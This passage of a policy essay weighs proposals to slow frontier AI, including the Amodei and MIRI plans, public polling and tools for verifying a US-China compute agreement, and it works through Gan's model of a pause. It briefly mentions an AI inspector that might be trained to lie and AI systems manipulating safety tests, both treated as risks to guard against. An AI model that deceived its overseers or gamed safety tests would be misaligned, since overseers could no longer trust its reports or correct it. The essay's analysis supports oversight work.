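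Amodei can reply that Anthropic has accepted embedded evaluators without waiting for its competitors. He also wants to let states pass stricter laws than the federal government in most areas, and to keep companies liable for carelessness even if they follow the rules. A company that only wanted protection would not choose these terms. But they don't settle who should decide the pace, and Karpf is right that it should not be the companies.

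An agreement's effect on competition depends on its design. If a speed limit applied only to the most advanced models, the followers could catch up while the leaders waited. MIRI's proposed treaty would instead preserve the leaders' advantage, because they could keep selling their existing models while nobody could train a better one.

The objection that China won't slow down is harder to answer. By Mowshowitz's account, Amodei replies that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. He supports three bills in Congress, including one on chip security.

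This reply works for a short delay but not for the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain, which is longer than the usual estimates of China's lag. Democracies could slow down for longer without China only if export controls delayed Chinese developers by about as much. Yet Amodei also wants China's cooperation, which such controls make less likely. MIRI's plan deals with this problem by giving China an equal place on the Council and giving up the American lead, which is why few people in Washington would accept it. Every version of the third step also depends on each side being able to check the other's compliance, which is a separate difficulty.

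Slowing down would also delay benefits, which matters to Amodei personally. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He argues that progress would still be fast with pacing. Even under MIRI's treaty, existing models would remain available for medical research.

Whether a delay is worthwhile depends heavily on its length, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that advanced AI would bring equal benefits every year for 50 years, but with a 10% chance of a catastrophe at the start that destroys them all. Going ahead at once would then yield 45 years of benefits on average. A one-year delay leaves 49 years, so it is better than going ahead at once if it cuts the risk from 10% to about 8%. A 20-year delay leaves at most 30 years of benefits, so it is worse even if it removes the risk completely.

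Supporters of a long halt must count more than 50 years of benefits as lost to extinction, which would kill everyone alive and end whatever future might have followed. If the benefits of AI would last 500 years, a 20-year delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk of extinction from 10% to about 6% or less. Scher and colleagues argue that governments already impose strict rules on industries such as nuclear power to prevent accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. That is a strong argument for anyone who accepts a 10% risk of extinction, but someone who puts the risk at 0.1% could reasonably prefer a short delay or none.

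Enforcement could also concentrate power. Under MIRI's treaty, two governments would at first decide who may train a large model and which research is legal, and their intelligence agencies would help find hidden chips. A government could use the same powers against critics or commercial rivals. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous, because whoever controlled a superintelligence could use it for surveillance, propaganda and repression. Their argument is persuasive if superintelligence is close, but if it is far away, people would live under the controls for decades to prevent something that might never have happened.

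Wider membership might reduce this danger. Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* criticises Amodei's plan for relying on too small a group. It proposes a United Nations process on verification, with a central role for the countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks. A body with broader legitimacy than any one coalition would then certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. This would give more countries a say, but the United States and China would be less likely to hand over that authority.

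### Public opinion

Americans seem to favour slowing AI development. In a national Reuters/Ipsos poll of 17 to 20 September 2026, 55% of respondents said a slowdown would be good, and 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, according to The Straits Times. The poll took place within days of Amodei's essay and a public warning from an Anthropic researcher who had resigned, so the figures may partly reflect that week's news.

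Earlier polls had similar results. The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025, and 64% said developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. Only 5% favoured fast development with little regulation. The institute campaigns for a prohibition, and its question combined a temporary ban with a permanent one, which raised the total.

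In the spring of 2025, Gallup surveyed more than 3,000 adults for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that wants America to stay ahead in AI. Asked to choose, 80% preferred keeping rules on safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred developing AI as quickly as possible even with fewer rules. This is stronger evidence than the Institute's poll because the question mentioned a drawback of the rules and the sponsor had no reason to want people to choose them. It still doesn't show whether Americans would accept a slowdown if China kept going.

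There is less evidence from China, and it concerns AI in general. In a 2024 Ipsos survey of nearly 24,000 adults in 32 countries, 83% of Chinese respondents thought that AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Ipsos interviews people online, and its Chinese respondents are more urban and better educated than the country's population as a whole. Someone who likes AI products may also want limits on superintelligence, so the figure is weak evidence of how the Chinese public would react to a treaty.

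## Could each side check that the other is keeping an agreement?

The United States and China could probably check compliance with a crude agreement today, such as one to switch off their largest data centres, but not with one that let some training continue within limits. The tools for checking such limits exist only as designs, laboratory tests and small pilots. Verification would not have to be perfect, since each state only needs to believe that its rival has more to lose than to gain by cheating.

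### What needs checking

Each side would want to know how much compute the other has, where it is, and what it is used for. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides this into three tasks for inspectors: following new chips from the factory into monitored data centres, finding existing chips that a country has not declared, and making sure that nobody uses the monitored chips for banned work. An agreement needs all three, because inspectors could monitor every declared data centre perfectly and still miss a secret one.

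Chips are easier to count than software. Ansari points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) that large training runs need buildings and a great deal of power. Engineers can also measure computing work as a number of operations.

Very few companies can make the most advanced chips. Taiwan's TSMC produces nearly all of them, three firms make the fast memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think other sources could account for many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unexplained. This tracing identifies the chips' owners but not necessarily their locations, and Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covered only about 15% of the chips.

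### Declarations and inspections

The table compares the main means of verification.

| Means | What it reveals | Secrets it could expose | Readiness in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Number, location and stated use of chips | Total capacity and plans for expansion | Some companies report to their own governments |
| Inspections | Whether declared chips are present, and what they do | Model weights, training methods, customers' data | Two American companies have promised access to evaluators; rivals have no access |
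| Chip tracking | Who received each chip | Suppliers and military purchases | Export licences cover part of the trade |
| Sealed monitoring devices | Whether chips are doing permitted work | Little if the design is sound | Laboratory tests and small pilots; meters inside chips are only designs |
| Whistle-blowers and intelligence | Undeclared sites and cheating at declared ones | Anything the source can see | In use, but not as part of any AI agreement |

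Verification starts with declarations, because inspectors need a list to check. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes a domestic version, California's frontier AI law, under which companies disclose how they manage risks and government bodies can check their claims. Compute is harder to check. Ansari finds that the European Union, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers' own figures and have had no independent technical way to confirm them.

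Cloud companies' billing records would be an easy cross-check, since they already show how many chips a customer used and for how long, but they don't cover chips that a developer owns and runs itself. A full declaration could also endanger the country that makes it, because a list of its data centres would help a rival plan sabotage.

Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include on-site inspectors, who could count chips, install cameras and check the machines against the declaration. MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, would at first give inspectors continuous physical access to the chips, then reduce visits as tamper-resistant controls became available.

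Inspectors can also simply confirm that a data centre is powered off, so a crude agreement is already possible. IFP, an American think tank, argued in August 2026 that a reliable international agreement would for now need intrusive inspections or data-centre shutdowns, so "pacing" might mean a pause. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, reaches the same conclusion and describes better tools as the way to turn the data centres back on. Governments would accept an agreement much more readily if it let hospitals and businesses keep using existing models.

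IFP discusses protecting each side's secrets by using an AI system as the inspector. It would read the sensitive files, report only whether the operator had broken the agreement, and then erase its memory. Both countries would need to be sure that nobody had trained the system to lie for the other side, which seems hard to establish with current methods.

### Chip tracking

A tracking system would record each new chip from the factory to its installation in a monitored data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten would also halt production at any factory that inspectors could not monitor. They think this could work today, because a factory for frontier chips would be too large and complex to build in secret. But China would have to open its own chip factories to foreigners, and both countries would have to reveal purchases by their armed forces.

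American export controls are only a partial substitute, because a licence shows who bought a chip but not where it is a year later. ChinaTechNews' *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026) describes an American investigation, begun in 2024, into foreign companies suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, including Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major buyer. Beijing has little reason to help enforce American controls, but it might accept a registry that covered both countries and guaranteed China's supply of chips.

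### Sealed monitoring devices

Monitoring devices could show what a chip is doing without revealing the model on it. The simplest devices measure electricity. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of the current that an AI chip drew while it was idle, training a model, or running a finished one (inference). Kimpson then fitted a statistical model to the idle and inference recordings, so that anything unlike them would raise an alarm. This method has the advantage of needing no examples of cheating.

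The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches of training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. When training alternated with permitted work, the monitor caught all 188 episodes, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

The results are impressive for such a simple sensor, but a data centre is a much harder setting. If 100,000 chips each produced false alarms at that rate, inspectors would receive about 11,000 an hour, so they would have to combine many signals before accusing anyone. The method also depends on trustworthy recordings of permitted work. An incomplete recording sets off alarms almost constantly, which inspectors would notice, but a corrupt one can make the monitor miss banned training without any warning. Someone both sides accept would therefore have to supervise the recording.

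Electric current shows what kind of work a chip is doing, but not which model it is running. Another approach is to record the data that enters and leaves a data centre, then repeat a random sample of the declared work on a trusted computer and compare the results. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a "Secure Gateway Device" to do the recording, but the device is so far only a schematic design.

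The repeat-and-compare method has reached the pilot stage. The engineering firm Amodo is building a system around a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. The start-up Lucid Computing has fitted monitoring equipment to servers in a research cluster, where a government-funded team tries to defeat it and publishes the results, including the failures. Amodo has an interest in being optimistic about tools it builds, so the published tests of Lucid's equipment will be better evidence.

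Cryptography might make some of this repetition unnecessary. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes research on mathematical proofs that a particular model produced a particular response. The company says such proofs could help check compliance with pacing rules. A valid proof would confirm the declared work, but inspectors would still have to account for every chip that had produced no proofs.

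Meters inside the chips are the furthest from use. They would count operations and could stop a chip at a set limit. One design would add 10,000 small security blocks to a chip, taking up less than 1% of its area. Nvidia's H100 already counts its own operations, but Nvidia meant the counters for debugging, not for use against a dishonest owner. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. By then chip production may be less concentrated, which would make it harder to put the meters in every chip.

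Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, distinguishes between checking that chips only run permitted models and checking that training stays within agreed limits. The first is probably easier and would suit a complete halt to training, but not Amodei's plan, which slows progress without stopping it. Even with inference-only checks, a company could use already trained AI agents to invent better training methods during a pause and apply them as soon as it ended.

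IFP estimates that barely 50 people worldwide work on the technical side of verification. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that more than 100 researchers and engineers attended a meeting on the subject in May, but the meeting also covered related fields such as confidential computing. IFP wants industry, charities and the US government to pay for shared test clusters, and to hold a contest with prizes for teams that break mock agreements undetected or catch others breaking them. A good cluster might cost tens of millions of dollars, which is cheap compared with a frontier data centre, and this work would be useful even if governments never agreed to slow down.

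### Finding what a country has not declared

Finding undeclared data centres is the hardest of the three tasks. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can find most sites with the equivalent of at least 10,000 H100 chips if nobody has tried to hide them. Smaller sites look increasingly like ordinary buildings. If a government is hiding its work, even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice.

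How much this matters depends on the limit in the agreement. Running at half speed, 10,000 H100s would take a little over two days to perform 10²⁴ operations, the most MIRI's draft treaty would allow for training a model. They would need more than six years to reach 10²⁷, the limit in two of the other proposals. An agreement with the higher limit could still work if a few sites of this size were missed, but it would permit much more capable models. Better training methods will make smaller sites more dangerous over time.

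Whistle-blowers and spies can reveal what satellites miss. A large secret project needs engineers, builders and electricity suppliers, any of whom might reveal it. Small sites are harder to expose this way because they employ fewer people and leave fewer records. Anyone who exposed a secret state project could also go to prison, and the Paris Call's confidential channels for whistle-blowers do not cover the United States or China.

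IFP wants American intelligence agencies to track foreign compute much as they track nuclear material in support of the IAEA. Unlike the other means, this needs no permission from the suspected country. But a government that accuses its rival using secret evidence must either reveal how it got the evidence, and perhaps lose the source, or ask other countries to take its word.

### Gan's model of a pause

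Even with good monitoring, an agreement might not last long. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, or learning from the leader's methods. In the model, diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month and at first accounts for 81% of the follower's progress.

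If the leader stops, there is less and less for the follower to copy as it approaches. It therefore takes longer than six months to catch up. In a simplified version where the follower's own research has a constant speed, the catch-up time is:

catch-up time = ln(1 + u) / δ

Here δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and u is the speed of diffusion divided by the speed of the follower's own research when the leader stops. If u is about 3.9, the follower takes twice as long as the original lead to catch up. In Gan's main example, the follower takes 12 months to catch up.

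Now suppose that both countries pause. Their models stop improving, but both countries keep installing chips, and their compute doubles every six months. After two years, each has 16 times as much compute. Gan assumes that four times as much compute doubles the speed of research, so a secret programme that begins at that point does its own research four times as fast as one that began on the first day. The catch-up time falls from 12 months to 5.74, although the visible gap between the countries has not changed. The fall is less than three-quarters because diffusion is no faster than before.

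The response window is how long the leader has to discover a secret advance and still restart its own programme before the follower overtakes it. It equals the catch-up time minus the time the restart takes, which Gan sets at zero in the main example. A fixed standard for detection can become useless as the pause continues. Discovering a secret programme after ten months would be soon enough if the programme began at the start of the pause, but too late if it began a year later, when the follower would need only 8.61 months to catch up.

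Gan then asks whether the countries would choose to cooperate. Survival is worth 1 to each country. Strategic control is worth another 4, which they share equally unless one cheats successfully.

| Outcome for one country | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | Cost | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 90% | 0.2 | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 |
| It advances and the rival does not respond | 80% | 0.8 | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2 |
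| Both race | 60% | 0.8 | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 80% | 0.2 | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both countries race. With monitoring, a cheat who gets caught in time ends up in a race worth 1.0, because the rival restarts. If p is the chance of being caught in time, cheating does not pay when:

2.5 ≥ 3.2(1 − p) + 1.0p

This gives p ≥ 0.7 / 2.2, so inspectors need at least about a 32% chance of detecting a secret advance within the response window. If they uncover such advances at an average rate of m times a month, and the window is w months long, the condition becomes m × w ≥ 0.383. A shorter window therefore requires a higher detection rate.

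Monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27m, where m = 0.383 / w and w is the length of the window in months. Cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country and racing is worth 1.0, so neither will accept a reduction of more than 1.5. The agreement therefore works only if 27 × 0.383 / w is at most 1.5, which requires a window of at least 6.89 months. Gan calls this minimum the critical window.

| Month of the pause | Catch-up time in months | Monitoring cost per country | Gain from cooperating | Worth joining? |
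|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 1.5 | No |

The catch-up time reaches the critical window at month 18.9. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but this would cost more than either country gains from the agreement. Plan A's pause would last five years, so it would need better terms than these.

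Gan tests several changes to the example:

| Change | Last month in which cooperation pays |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

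Matched safety research helps because it makes a joint pause safer, and so more valuable, without making cheating more attractive. With monitoring at half the cost, the limit is 31.8 months because the pause is planned to end at month 36. After month 31.8, a secret programme would no longer have time to catch up before the leader restarted.

The last row is discouraging for an agreement between the United States and China if Chinese developers get more chips. A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, which is shorter than the critical window, although an agreement could still begin if monitoring cost half as much. American chip controls might therefore make a pause easier to keep, even while they make China less willing to join one.

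In the model, extra compute shortens the window, so a pause that also stopped countries from adding chips would keep it at 12 months, though Gan does not test this. Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, including MIRI's, cap chip production. But a cap would also limit the compute available for medicine and ordinary business, so governments might prefer to pay for more monitoring.

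### How far to rely on the dates

The dates depend on many assumptions. Gan chose the payoffs, the chances of catastrophe and the cost of monitoring, and says there is no evidence on which to base the values for survival and control. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project's judgement. Gan also assumes that the follower always has 12 months to respond if the leader cheats. If that window also shrinks as compute grows, cooperation might last only until month 12.4.

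The risk of catastrophe can change the result in either direction. The AI Futures Project's scenario is much more dangerous than Gan's payoffs imply. At that level of risk, a country that caught its rival cheating would at first rather wait than join the race. Its threat to restart is not believable until safety research has made racing less dangerous, so cooperation works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

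The assumption that being overtaken is decisive is also questionable. In the model, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts at month 36 and still reaches the final stage of AI development first. The response window therefore matters only if the follower could use its temporary lead to do something important, such as disabling the leader's systems.

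The general result is more reliable than any of the dates. If compute keeps growing and nothing else changes, a secret advance takes less time, so an agreement with fixed inspection rules gets weaker over time. Negotiators could tighten the rules on a schedule or review the agreement every year.

### Whether restraint needs trust

Asia Society observes that people usually treat talks between the United States and China on AI as a problem of strategic engagement and trust. If restraint requires trust, designing inspections has little point until relations improve. Wagman, who once led Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, argues that the two sides don't need trust if each has enough confidence that the other is also bound. Wagman thinks perfect verification is impossible, but that cheating can be likely enough to fail, and have serious enough consequences, that complying is the better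 choice.

Wagman would ask the governments to agree only on which catastrophes to avoid, leaving aside privacy, censorship and military use. They would choose warning signs in advance, such as AI doing more AI research by itself, cleverer attempts to manipulate safety tests, or a sudden rise in compute use. If these signs showed that danger was growing faster than the safeguards, specified work would slow or stop. Rivals might detect a rise in compute use from outside, but they would need access to a company's models or records to check the other two signs.

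In Gan's model, a 32% chance of being caught is enough to make cheating unprofitable, which partly supports Wagman.

But a rival might take the risk even when monitoring would deter most governments, and at Gan's threshold its secret advance would succeed 68% of the time. A leader who wanted a 90% chance of catching it would have to spend about 5.2 on monitoring at the start of the pause, more than three times the gain from cooperating. Leaders also have to guess how much their rival wants to win. If an unanswered advance were worth 6 to the rival instead of 3.2, the chance of detection needed to deter it would rise from 32% to 70%. A government that knows little about its rival's aims would need a wide margin of safety, and it could not learn those aims from inspections.

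Both sides would also have to trust the monitoring equipment, and each might suspect the other of tampering with a device or using it to spy. Ansari suggests the IAEA's standard, which accepts equipment that can be tampered with as long as tampering leaves visible signs. A broken seal would then be a reason for an inspection. The two countries could also develop the equipment together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, discusses how to carry out such research so that both sides trust the results. If Chinese and American engineers had both tried and failed to defeat a device, neither government would have to rely on the other's assurance that it was secure.

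Wagman therefore seems right that countries can start without trusting each other. The United States and the Soviet Union did not trust each other in 1972, but they set up a commission where each could ask about suspicious activity before accusing the other of a breach. An AI agreement would need such a commission even more, because its monitors will raise false alarms, a problem Gan's model leaves out. If a country restarted its programme at every alarm, faulty sensors could end the agreement even if nobody had cheated.
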